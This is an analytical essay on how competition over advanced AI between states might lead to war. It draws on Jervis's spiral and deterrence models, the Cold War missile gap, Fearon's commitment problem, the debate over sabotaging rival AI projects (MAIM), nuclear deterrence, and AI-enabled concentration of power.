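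If there were 50 proxy conflicts and 41.4 per cent of them brought the superpowers close to war, de-escalation would have had to succeed about 97 per cent of the time to give even odds of avoiding war throughout. At a 90 per cent success rate, the expected number of wars would have been about two. If AI made de-escalation less reliable, the consequences could be severe.

However, an adversary can defy a great power's commitment to an ally without coming close to war with that power. If only 2 per cent of the conflicts had come that close, the most likely number of wars would have been zero even if de-escalation had failed half the time, and losing de-escalation would matter much less. The absence of war limits the product of these two rates, but it doesn't show which of them was low.

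### From tension to catastrophe

Stephen Clare's 2022 model continues past war to existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Clare traces three groups of paths to that outcome. Tension between great powers can make other dangers worse without any fighting, a war between them can cause the catastrophe itself, and such a war can leave the world vulnerable to a later disaster or to permanent domination by the winner.

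He gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities together. On the most important path, states invent new weapons of enormous power, which he considers more than 50 per cent likely this century. He puts the chance that they then deploy these weapons at 5 to 30 per cent without a great-power war and 30 to 70 per cent with one. He puts the chance that deployment leads to catastrophe at 0.1 to 15 per cent without such a war and 0.5 to 25 per cent with one.

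Values from within those ranges illustrate the effect of war. If the invention is 60 per cent likely, and without a war deployment is 15 per cent likely and leads to catastrophe 2 per cent of the time, the chance of catastrophe is 0.18 per cent. If war raises the chance of deployment to 50 per cent and the chance that deployment leads to catastrophe to 3 per cent, the overall chance rises fivefold, to 0.9 per cent. Clare estimates the total risk from great-power war before 2100 at 1 to 2 per cent, with more than 99 per cent of it coming from new weapons. The result therefore depends heavily on the last step, from deployment to catastrophe, where the high end of his range without a war is 150 times the low end.

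The model is less helpful on how competition leads to war. Clare uses his own estimate of the chance of war as his measure of international tension, so the link between tension and war is true by definition and can't be tested. His calculation also omits the paths by which tension does harm without war, because he was too uncertain about them. Several academics he consulted disliked the model, partly because it lacks feedback, such as new weapons making tension worse.

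Clare did most of this work at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. The organisation's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* later grouped seven effects of technological competition under war, accidents and the spread of dangerous technologies. It describes the size of these effects, and even the direction of some, as very uncertain.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) compares the effects of AI more simply, by counting how many sources of risk each one contributes to. Tension between states contributes to five of the six sources in its diagram. The paper calls such comparisons "speculative at best", because one strong causal link can matter more than five weak ones.

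### Cause, consequence or coincidence

Even good data on racing and threat could mislead an analyst about which causes which. Imagine 100 pairs of rival states:

| | High threat | Low threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 30 | 20 |
| **Not racing** | 15 | 35 |

Threat is high in 60 per cent of the racing pairs and 30 per cent of the others, as in the worked example. But the same table could arise if racing had no effect on threat. Suppose 45 pairs were already frightened and 30 of them decided to race, while only 20 of the 55 calm pairs did. Ending every race would then leave 45 frightened pairs and prevent none of the wars that fear would have caused. A confounder, such as an old territorial dispute, could also produce the pattern by causing both racing and fear.

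Fear and racing probably cause each other. Causal graphs of this kind cannot contain loops, so an analyst has to give each variable a date. Fear in 2024 may affect racing in 2025, which may affect fear in 2026. Comparing pairs that were equally fearful in 2024 removes some of the reverse causation, but not all of it, because a government may race in 2025 over a danger it expects in 2026 that the 2024 measurements did not capture.

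*BayesGmed* (2022), which describes software for mediation analysis, lists four conditions for separating natural direct and indirect effects. Applied to AI competition, they are:

- No unmeasured variable affects both racing and war. A dispute over Taiwan could do so.
- No unmeasured variable affects both perceived threat and war. A new leader who is both suspicious and willing to fight could do so.
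- No unmeasured variable affects both racing and perceived threat. A naval collision could frighten two governments and lead them to spend more on AI.
- No variable that racing changes affects both perceived threat and war, even if the analyst has measured it.

In the model with two mediators, the last condition fails because racing changes the concentration of power between states, which affects both threat and war. The worked example avoids the problem only by assuming that the effects add up. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) describes several alternatives. An analyst can calculate upper and lower bounds, test how much the answer changes under different assumptions, or estimate interventional effects. For these, the analyst asks how the chance of war would change if high threat became as common among racing pairs as it is among non-racing pairs. The controlled direct effect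 requires only the first two conditions, which is another reason to prefer it.

### Too few wars to estimate

In the first worked example, racing raises the chance of war from 1.9 to 2.8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical threshold, a researcher would need about 4,400 racing pairs and the same number of non-racing pairs, all independent of each other. There are only a handful of great-power pairs, and they aren't independent, because great-power wars tend to involve several pairs at once. The lack of a world war since 1945 is also little help, since Clare thinks it fits both a steady risk of rare large wars and a real fall in the risk. He gives each explanation a probability of at least 30 per cent.

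Crises are more common than wars. Kempkey and colleagues cite a database of 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, which could help an analyst estimate how often fear or a shift in power leads to a confrontation. The analyst would still have to judge how likely a crisis is to lead to war between nuclear-armed states, and such judgements can differ widely. If experts estimate that racing raises the chance of high threat by anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and that high threat raises the risk of war by anywhere from 0.5 to 10 percentage points, then the effect of racing through threat is between 0.05 and 5 percentage points.

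An analyst can still draw some conclusions without narrowing that range. The effect along a single path is the product of its steps, so halving the rise in threat does as much good as halving the danger of high threat, whatever the true numbers are. The choice between these policies then depends on which is easier to achieve. Comparing the path through threat with the path through power is harder because it requires at least a rough estimate of each effect's size.

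## How perceived threat turns competition into confrontation

In the causal model, fear of a rival lies between AI competition and war, so an analyst needs to know how a government comes to feel threatened. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer wrote perceived threat as a product:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula that perceived threat equals capability times intent, which defence analysts still use, to an article by Singer on disarmament. If either factor is zero, there is no perceived threat. France has nuclear weapons that could destroy American cities, but American officials don't worry about them because they put French intent near zero. A hostile militia that cannot reach the United States is not much of a threat either. Singer wanted to reduce capability by placing weapons in the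 custody of the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended instead because the hostile intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

Suppose perceived threat is a rival's capability multiplied by its intent, the probability that it would use that capability to attack. Suppose also that an advance in AI raises the rival's capability from 4 to 8 on some scale. If intent is 0.05, perceived threat rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If intent is 0.5, it rises from 2 to 4, an increase ten times as large. On this account, AI competition should be most dangerous between states that already distrust each other.

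The formula is only a rough guide, because estimates of capability and intent affect each other. A government that learns of a rival's crash programme may conclude that the rival is both stronger and more hostile. If estimated capability rises from 4 to 8 and estimated intent from 0.2 to 0.4, perceived threat, the product of the two, quadruples. Many formal models include only one of these factors. According to Saperstein's *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"* (1994), Richardson's equations and their successors track arms, while later models track how friendly or hostile nations are to each other.

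### Firmness and restraint

A government that feels threatened can respond with restraint or with firmness, for example by arming or making threats. Either response can backfire. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes two models of how this happens.

In the spiral model, two states overestimate each other's hostility although they could settle their differences. Each relies on threats to keep the peace, and the other takes those threats as proof of hostility. In the deterrence model, one state really is aggressive and underestimates the others' willingness to fight. Their concessions encourage it to demand more, until it goes too far and starts a war.

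| | Rival is defensive | Rival is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Firmness** | Rival takes fright and arms (spiral model) | Rival holds back |
| **Restraint** | Tension eases | Rival sees weakness and demands more (deterrence model) |

Jervis says the dispute over these models is mostly about what the rival wants. A state could accept both models and still not know which to apply.

Let r be the probability that the rival is aggressive, S the loss from frightening a defensive rival, and D the loss from emboldening an aggressive one. Firmness is better when r × D is greater than (1 − r) × S, which is the same as r being greater than S/(S + D). If S is 10 and D is 30, firmness is better when r is above 25 per cent. If S is 90 and D is still 30, r has to be above 75 per cent.

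Jervis quotes an argument by Richard Perle, an American defence official, that amounts to setting S close to zero. Perle said that the United States should build up its arms if it was unsure of Soviet intentions, because if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful it would only have wasted money. According to the spiral model, the build-up could also make a peaceful rival dangerous. Anyone who favours speeding up a national AI programme as a precaution can make the same argument, but speeding up could likewise make a peaceful rival dangerous.

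Jervis recommends policies that will not fail disastrously if a state misjudges its rival. A state might continue its military AI research while offering inspections to show that its systems don't control nuclear weapons. If such a mixed policy leads to a loss of 5 against either kind of rival, then with S at 10 and D at 30 it is the best choice whenever r is between 17 and 50 per cent. Jervis admits that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how to design such policies.

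Some rivals fit both columns of the table because they are both greedy and insecure. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that both models overlook such states. Because firmness frightens these states and restraint tempts them, a mixed policy may be necessary even when the rival's motives are well understood.

### Recognising the situation

A course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, lists what a state would need to know to choose between threats and concessions:

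- Does the rival have large aims beyond those it declares, and does it think of itself as an aggressor? A conscious aggressor will assume that others have seen through it and will read a concession as weakness.
- Are its demands legitimate, and does it believe they are? Giving way to an illegitimate demand sets a wider precedent.
- How strong is it? A strong state is more likely to conclude that its threats produced the concession.
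- Would the concession make it stronger? If so, it may then be able to take what it could not take before.

In AI, concessions that might look alike can differ in how much they strengthen a rival. Giving a rival advanced chips would help it build stronger systems and then demand more, whereas sharing a method for preventing accidents might add little to its power.

The hardest question is what a rival wants. Jervis notes that governments have sometimes asked their adversaries directly. Reading a rival's private messages would be more informative, but a rival that knew of the access could use it to deceive. Even a correct answer may not stay correct, because, as Jervis argued in 1978, a state that is content today may become dissatisfied later.

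A series of hostile moves doesn't show that fear caused a conflict. American and Japanese threats escalated throughout the 1930s, but Jervis thinks they mostly revealed an existing conflict, since Japan would risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China. Two governments that keep expanding their AI programmes in response to each other may be frightened by each other's programmes, or may have had incompatible aims from the start.

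A state's fear of its rival can also be accurate. Another MIT OpenCourseWare handout reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception, and separately treats spirals that come from competition for security. In a security dilemma, explaining motives better would achieve little because the weapons are alarming whatever their owner intends, so the two states would have to limit their capabilities.

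Jervis judges that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders assume that their own peaceful motives are obvious. As American troops advanced towards the Chinese border during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene, because it understood that the United States was no threat. After China did intervene, American leaders attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility. Leaders also notice new weapons and crises more readily than quiet cooperation.

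If Jervis is right, a government that puts r at 30 per cent should perhaps lower its estimate. In the example with S at 10 and D at 30, that could be enough to make restraint better than firmness. But he also says that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so the known cases may make this bias look more common than it is.

### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s show how far a government can misjudge a rival's capability. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and soon afterwards launched the first two Sputnik satellites. The launches proved that the Soviet Union could build a missile able to reach the United States, but American analysts had little evidence about how many it would build.

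The CIA's internal account, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), records how the estimates changed:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers expected in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in operation |

The February 1960 forecast was therefore about 6 to 20 times the September 1961 figure, which itself proved somewhat high.

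The analysts knew their evidence was poor. In a draft briefing of February 1961, Sherman Kent wrote that they would have preferred to give no numbers for Soviet deployment, but felt they had to because the ICBM was so grave a threat. They reasoned from what Soviet industry could produce and how much they thought Soviet leaders would value the missiles, and did not treat the lack of firm evidence of deployment as evidence that there was none. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design.

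Estimates of intent also influenced estimates of capability. The head of Air Force intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at about 50 in a dissent from the September 1961 estimate, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). One of his four reasons was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. Anyone who put his figure into Singer's formula would count Soviet hostility twice, once as intent and again as capability. Soviet propaganda encouraged this kind of mistake by exaggerating the country's ICBM strength.

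The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the gap that alarmed Washington came from comparing the missiles the United States then planned to build with mistaken forecasts of Soviet missiles. The Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations struggled to make policy in response. The United States built missiles quickly and was well ahead by 1961, as in the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe.

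It is less certain how much of the American build-up resulted from the estimates. The CIA says that its estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames public comparisons of the two countries' programmes and the wider reaction to the Soviet launches. The agency has an interest in that conclusion, although Sputnik would have alarmed Americans even without a secret forecast. The case is good evidence that perceived threat can lead a state into an arms race, but not that it leads to war, since no war followed.

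Better intelligence corrected the error. Bird (2013), in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, credits the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites with the breakthroughs, and CIA (1975) dates the end of the "information gap" to late 1961. The September 1961 estimate describes one missile complex under construction at Yur'ya, with eight launchers in four pairs, a rail spur and anti-aircraft missiles nearby.

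### Why AI is harder to count

A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture doesn't show which models are running inside or what they can do. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, discusses several reasons why estimates of AI capability are so uncertain.

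Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, writes that much of the important progress in AI is hidden in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, with no equivalent of a missile count. Private companies lead the work, and their aims can differ from their governments'. A foreign government may therefore mistake a company's commercial decision for a move by the state.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is more hopeful about measuring computing power, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres are conspicuous. Companies and governments can already make informed estimates of how much computing power others have. But a country may use data centres abroad, the same chips have many uses, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Suppose an observer knows that a rival has between 80 and 120 units of computing power, and that its algorithms get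 between one and three times as much from each unit as the observer's own. The rival's effective computing power is then between 80 and 360 units.

Tests of finished models don't remove the uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is stronger, and both could enter a war expecting to win. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised its systems.

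Civilian and military uses of AI also overlap. A data centre that trains a model for drug research could train one for cyberattacks, whereas an ICBM launcher has one purpose. This makes a rival's intent, as well as its capability, harder to estimate. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that checking how a country uses AI would require intrusive access to its military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that would make military systems recognisable. Rivals could then see part of a complying state's military effort, but they would still have to worry about civilian models that it could convert quickly.

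Secrecy can also be deliberate. Karl Mueller's essay in the same collection includes hardening and concealing facilities among the ways to discourage an attack on AI projects. Concealment may protect a project, but it also makes rivals less certain about what the project can do. Mueller emphasises that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true.

Uncertainty about a rival's capability does not always increase perceived threat. If a government thinks the capability is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6, its average estimate is 4, the same as if it knew the capability was 4. Perceived threat is higher only if the government plans for the worst case, or if a capability of 6 would be far more than three times as harmful as one of 2. The missile analysts favoured high estimates because underestimating a nuclear threat seemed worse than overestimating it. Governments that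 regard advanced AI as a possible threat to their survival have the same reason to favour high estimates.

### Whether faster development would bring clarity

Kreps concludes that uncertainty about AI is more dangerous than speed. She sees the greatest danger in a long "pre-AGI zone", in which states do not know one another's capabilities, intentions or red lines. If states got through it quickly and let rivals follow their progress, they would have less time to miscalculate. She also expects AGI to help by simulating crises and warning leaders how a rival might interpret a blockade or a new military doctrine. Governments could keep their own systems but agree on common ways of testing them.

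Her argument assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments and leading companies can observe useful signs of one another's progress, such as test results and the scale of training. She acknowledges that an open state could be at a disadvantage against a secretive rival, and that authoritarian states might refuse to be open.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. He expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The superpowers had years to develop the idea of mutual deterrence and set up arms talks and hotlines, but advances in AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. He warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene, and of attacks by states that fear a rival is about to neutralise their nuclear weapons.

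The two arguments concern different parts of the total risk, which depends on how long the uncertain period lasts and how dangerous each year of it is. If there is a 1 per cent chance of war each year, the risk over 20 years is about 18 per cent, and halving the period reduces it to about 10 per cent. But if going twice as fast raises the yearly chance to 3 per cent, the risk over 10 years is about 26 per cent. Kreps is right only if doubling the pace less than doubles the yearly danger. If Brundage's forecast is correct, the uncertain period will be short in any case, so acceleration could save little time.

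A race may also destroy the openness that Kreps's argument requires. Governments and companies that fear losing have more reason to hide their progress, and Kreps does not show that they would become more open as they sped up development. Regular reporting of large training runs, or audits that protect trade secrets, could reduce uncertainty without speeding up development.

Kreps cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as evidence that uncertainty is dangerous. The missile gap only partly supports this. Better intelligence corrected American fears about the number of Soviet missiles, but the Cuban missile crisis still came about a year later, in October 1962. A government can know how many missiles a rival has without knowing where the rival will put them or what it will risk to keep them there. Accurate information also calms a government only if the truth is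 less alarming than what it had imagined.

### Measuring the reaction to AI news

Kreps draws on Jervis's theory and Cold War history, not on surveys or experiments, so her essay does not establish how much news of a rival's AI progress raises perceived threat or support for racing. A survey experiment could measure both. Researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that a rival country had overtaken theirs in AI, and tell the rest that nothing had changed. They would then ask everyone how likely the rival was to attack and whether their own country should speed up its AI development.

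If 40 per cent of the people who heard no news supported speeding up, researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 50 per cent, and about 1,500 in each to detect a rise to 45 per cent. They could also vary whether the country was an ally or an adversary. Singer's formula implies that the news should raise perceived threat more for an adversary.

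A rise in support for racing would not prove that fear caused it, because people may also want their country to win for prestige or jobs. The researchers could therefore tell some participants, again at random, that inspectors had confirmed the rival's system had no military use. If their support for racing then fell, perceived threat would be the more likely explanation. However, members of the public don't decide whether to go to war, and they lack officials' secret intelligence. The missile analysts were specialists who had such intelligence, and they still overestimated the Soviet force several times over.

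## How concentration of power could give a motive for attack

A government that feels safe today may still attack because it expects to be at its rival's mercy in ten years. Concentration of power between states, meaning how unequally they share military and economic strength, is therefore most dangerous when it is about to change. Concentration of power within a state affects who must agree before it goes to war. Most published work concerns power between states.

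### Why a bargain can fail

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end would both do better to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney imagines a strong country with an 80 per cent chance of beating a weak one. If the weak country handed over 80 per cent of the expected spoils, both would avoid the losses of war. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

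One of his answers is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has reason to exaggerate them. Delaney repeats a story that the Soviet Union flew the same fighter planes over its parades more than once so that foreigners would overcount them.

His other main answer is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its later strength. Its rival may then start a preventive war, an attack to stop another state from becoming stronger later. This can happen even when both governments know exactly how strong each is and will be. Better intelligence corrected the mistaken belief in a missile gap, but it would not solve this problem and might confirm the weaker side's fears.

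In Fearon's formal version, a rising state R and a declining state D divide something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. R would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ from the next period onwards. The winner keeps everything permanently, and fighting reduces D's payoff by c. A payoff one period later is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ is less than one.

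Once R is stronger, it will offer D only just enough to keep D from fighting. The most R can do to buy peace now is to give D everything for one period. Even that is not enough if

δp₂ − p₁ > (1 − δ)²c

If δ = 0.9, receiving 1 in every period for ever is worth 10 today. If c = 1 and R's chance of winning jumps from 40 to 80 per cent, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.01, so D attacks. Fighting now gives D a 60 per cent chance of a prize worth 10, less the cost of 1, for an expected value of 5. If D waits, it gets at most 1 now and 0.1 in each later period, which is worth 1.9 today. Both would do better than war under a permanent split worth 5.5 to D and 4.5 to R, but R would have no reason to keep to it once it was stronger.

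Now suppose that R's chance of winning rises from 40 to 80 per cent in ten steps of 4 points. At the first step, fighting is still worth 5 to D, but waiting is worth up to 5.14, because D can have one good period and then fight with a 56 per cent chance of winning. Waiting can be worth more than fighting at every later step too, so R can always offer D enough to keep the peace, even though the final gap is just as large.

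Robert Powell made the general point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more from one period to the next than the two states would save by not fighting. The speed of a shift therefore matters as well as its size.

A state has no motive to attack if war would be destructive enough. In the example with the sudden jump, D gets 1 by waiting if R concedes everything for one period, so D would not attack if its losses from fighting exceeded 5. In a nuclear war, each side would probably lose more than everything in dispute was worth. A nuclear-armed state would therefore have a motive for preventive war only if it thought it could keep the fighting limited.

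### AI as a sudden shift

AI could abruptly concentrate power if it gave one state a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman name two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The gain in military capability would have to be extremely rapid, since rivals could match a gradual one, and it would have to undermine their nuclear deterrents.

Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Earlier treaties would then not restrain it, because nobody could punish it for breaking them. He concludes that advanced AI creates an especially severe commitment problem and a significant risk of war. One reader of his essay, who had studied the question, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent. Another expected other governments to see superintelligence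 mostly as a commercial product, with military uses that appear too slowly to alarm them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. If the state lost control of its AI system, it would endanger everyone. If it kept control, it could threaten its rivals' survival. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, by covertly degrading its training runs, launching cyberattacks or bombing data centres. The paper concludes that no state would make such a bid, because each would expect this response.

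"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The paper recommends that states keep the situation stable by telling each other in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

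People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that the technology would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the same assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and would have reason to attack before it was finished. The two countries might hope to limit the war by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons.

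*The Manhattan Trap* considers three ways to avoid this danger, none of which supports the case for racing. Rivals might not understand the stakes, but that contradicts the second assumption. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or rivals might expect to win the race themselves, in which case the United States could lose it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing defeats its own purpose and that states should instead agree not to build superintelligence, with verification.

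The paper's argument depends on AI bringing a decisive advantage. A reader who doubts that it would can dismiss the danger of attack, but also loses the main military reason for racing. The argument is weaker against a government that wants a general technological lead, which the paper treats as a separate aim.

### Whether an attack would pay

Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their framework has four main variables: the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is (quoted in Jack Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*).

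A simple inequality, which is not from their paper, shows how these variables combine. Leaving aside the direct cost of the attack, a state gains by attacking if

d × h × s × L > e × N

Here d is the probability that the rival's project would bring a decisive advantage, h is the probability that the rival would use it against the state, and s is the probability that an attack would prevent it. L is the loss from being dominated, e is the probability that the attack leads to nuclear war, and N is the loss from such a war.

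| Beliefs of the state's leaders, with N twice as large as L | Attack pays if e is below |
|---|---|
| d = 0.1, h = 0.5, s = 0.5 | 1.25% |
| d = 0.5, h = 0.5, s = 0.5 | 6.25% |
| d = 1, h = 1, s = 1 | 50% |

The first two rows use values of d close to those of Delaney and his more sceptical reader. Even with Delaney's value, an attack makes sense only if the risk of escalation is low, because the state benefits only if the rival would have gained a decisive advantage and used it against the state, and the attack stops the rival. The last row describes leaders who have no doubts. Burdette and Demelash also think that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark points out the awkward implication that explaining the potential of advanced AI to political leaders could make war more likely.

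Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think the real values are unfavourable to an attacker. Officials may regard superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers d. Cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, which lowers s. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which raises the expected cost of escalation, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over seemingly harmless research. But Rendall and colleagues also think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

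Peter Wildeford and Delaney criticised MAIM in a 2025 post, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. One difficulty is that sabotage may only delay a project. If each cyberattack delays the rival by three months, a state that needs a year to catch up has to succeed four times. If each attack has a 5 per cent chance of leading to war, four of them have a combined chance of about 19 per cent. Delaney can doubt that sabotage would work and still worry about war, because a state that could not stop its rival covertly might turn to open force.

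States can attack data centres openly. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But the strikes were part of its conflict with the United States, not an attempt to stop an AI project, and neither target was in a nuclear-armed state.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Fearon's model may explain why. A state that alone has AGI, and expects a rival to acquire it soon, is the declining state in that model even though it is the stronger of the two. It also knows that AGI is real, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. The state with AGI may also expect its new capabilities to reduce its losses from an attack. In some race models a large lead lets the leader be more careful, but in those models the leader cannot use its lead to keep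 others from catching up.

According to Clark, Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing and hardening data centres as a remedy, so that an attack on a few sites cannot stop development. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

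These proposals conflict with MAIM, which requires data centres to stay vulnerable. In the middle row of the table, hardening that cut s from 0.5 to 0.1 would make an attack worthwhile only if the risk of escalation was below 1.25 per cent, instead of 6.25 per cent. But a state that wanted to dominate the others would also have less to fear from sabotage. Hardening is the better policy if mistaken or unnecessary attacks are a greater danger than bids for dominance. The low estimate of d favours hardening, because it implies that most projects a frightened rival might attack would never have brought dominance.

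### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Fearon himself doubts that AI would create a severe commitment problem between nuclear powers. In his essay in Kreps and colleagues, he notes that North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He argues that the extra wealth and arms AI might bring would not let one nuclear power conquer another, since the United States cannot overthrow the North Korean government even with a vast advantage in wealth and conventional arms.

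To overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Suppose the enemy has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 13 per cent. If AI raised the chance for each weapon to 99.9 per cent, there would still be an 18 per cent chance that at least one survived.

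The calculation would be different if one cyberattack could disable the whole arsenal through its command system. Fearon expects states to respond by further isolating these systems from outside networks, and thinks an attack would disable them only temporarily. A state could overwhelm missile defences with decoys and missiles that change course, or avoid them by smuggling small nuclear devices into the enemy's country. American missile defence already seems to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

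Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn nuclear deterrence and leave rivals subject to one state's will, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries in many ways without removing their deterrents. Fearon's argument is aimed at the monopoly. He accepts that AI could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. A nuclear power that expected only such losses would have much less reason to risk a preventive war.

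Fearon also accepts that AI could temporarily make some existing nuclear forces less secure. He guesses that a leader would be unlikely to exploit this with a planned first strike, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable.

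His case against one nuclear power gaining a decisive advantage over another is nonetheless the most detailed in this debate, and it makes a low value of d more plausible than a high one. But his case reduces the danger of war only if governments find it convincing, because d stands for what an attacker's leaders believe.

### Concentrated capabilities and past wars

J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey tested whether concentration goes with war in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965* (1972). They used figures for population, industry and military strength to calculate each great power's share of the total. With N powers, and s standing for each one's share, their index of concentration is

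√[(sum of s² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

The concentration index is 0 if all the powers are equal and 1 if one of them has everything. Greater concentration was associated with more war among the great powers in the nineteenth century, but with less in the twentieth.

Edward Mansfield found a different pattern in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (1992). Wars involving great powers began most often when concentration was intermediate, and less often when it was low or high. Both studies could be right if concentration was mostly on the rising side of Mansfield's curve in the nineteenth century and on the falling side in the twentieth. But Singer and colleagues had fewer than thirty five-year periods to work with, and the two world wars strongly affect the results for the later ones, so a few events may explain much of the change in the pattern between centuries.

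Neither result is a good test of the commitment problem. If five powers have shares of 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, the index is 0.32. It is still 0.32 if the two leaders change places, although that kind of shift could make the declining leader attack. Singer and colleagues also measured how far shares had moved between powers, which would register the change. But a government starts a preventive war to prevent a shift it expects, so if the war succeeds, the shift never appears in the data.

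These studies therefore do not establish whether a wider gap between the United States and China would make war more or less likely. Case studies of what governments expected and how they responded are more informative about the motive.

### Concentration of power within a state

Leaders who want a war need soldiers to fight it, officials to organise it and, in many countries, a legislature to pay for it. Some of these people may refuse. If AI systems did their work, the few people who controlled them would need less cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that Fearon cites, describes how a head of state, military officials or the leaders of an AI project could create an AI workforce loyal only to them, and perhaps control armies of robots and drones.

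Suppose an attack requires the cooperation of five officials, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all five cooperate is 33 per cent. If AI replaces three of them, the chance rises to 64 per cent. Real officials influence one another, so the true effect could be smaller, but a leader who needs fewer officials still faces fewer people who can refuse.

Leaders may also escape many of the losses from a war. In the example with the sudden jump in power, a state would not attack if its losses from war exceeded 5, so losses of 12 would deter it. But a leader who enjoyed all the gains and bore only a third of the losses would count them as 4, and would attack. Voters, soldiers and legislators who bear the remaining losses can prevent such a war only while they have some power over the leader.

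In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to dominate other states would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home. They expect racing to make this concentration of power worse, because a project that must be fast and secret allows no public debate. The RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe provide a little support for this argument, because the more aggressive response some participants favoured would have required bypassing the US government's normal processes.

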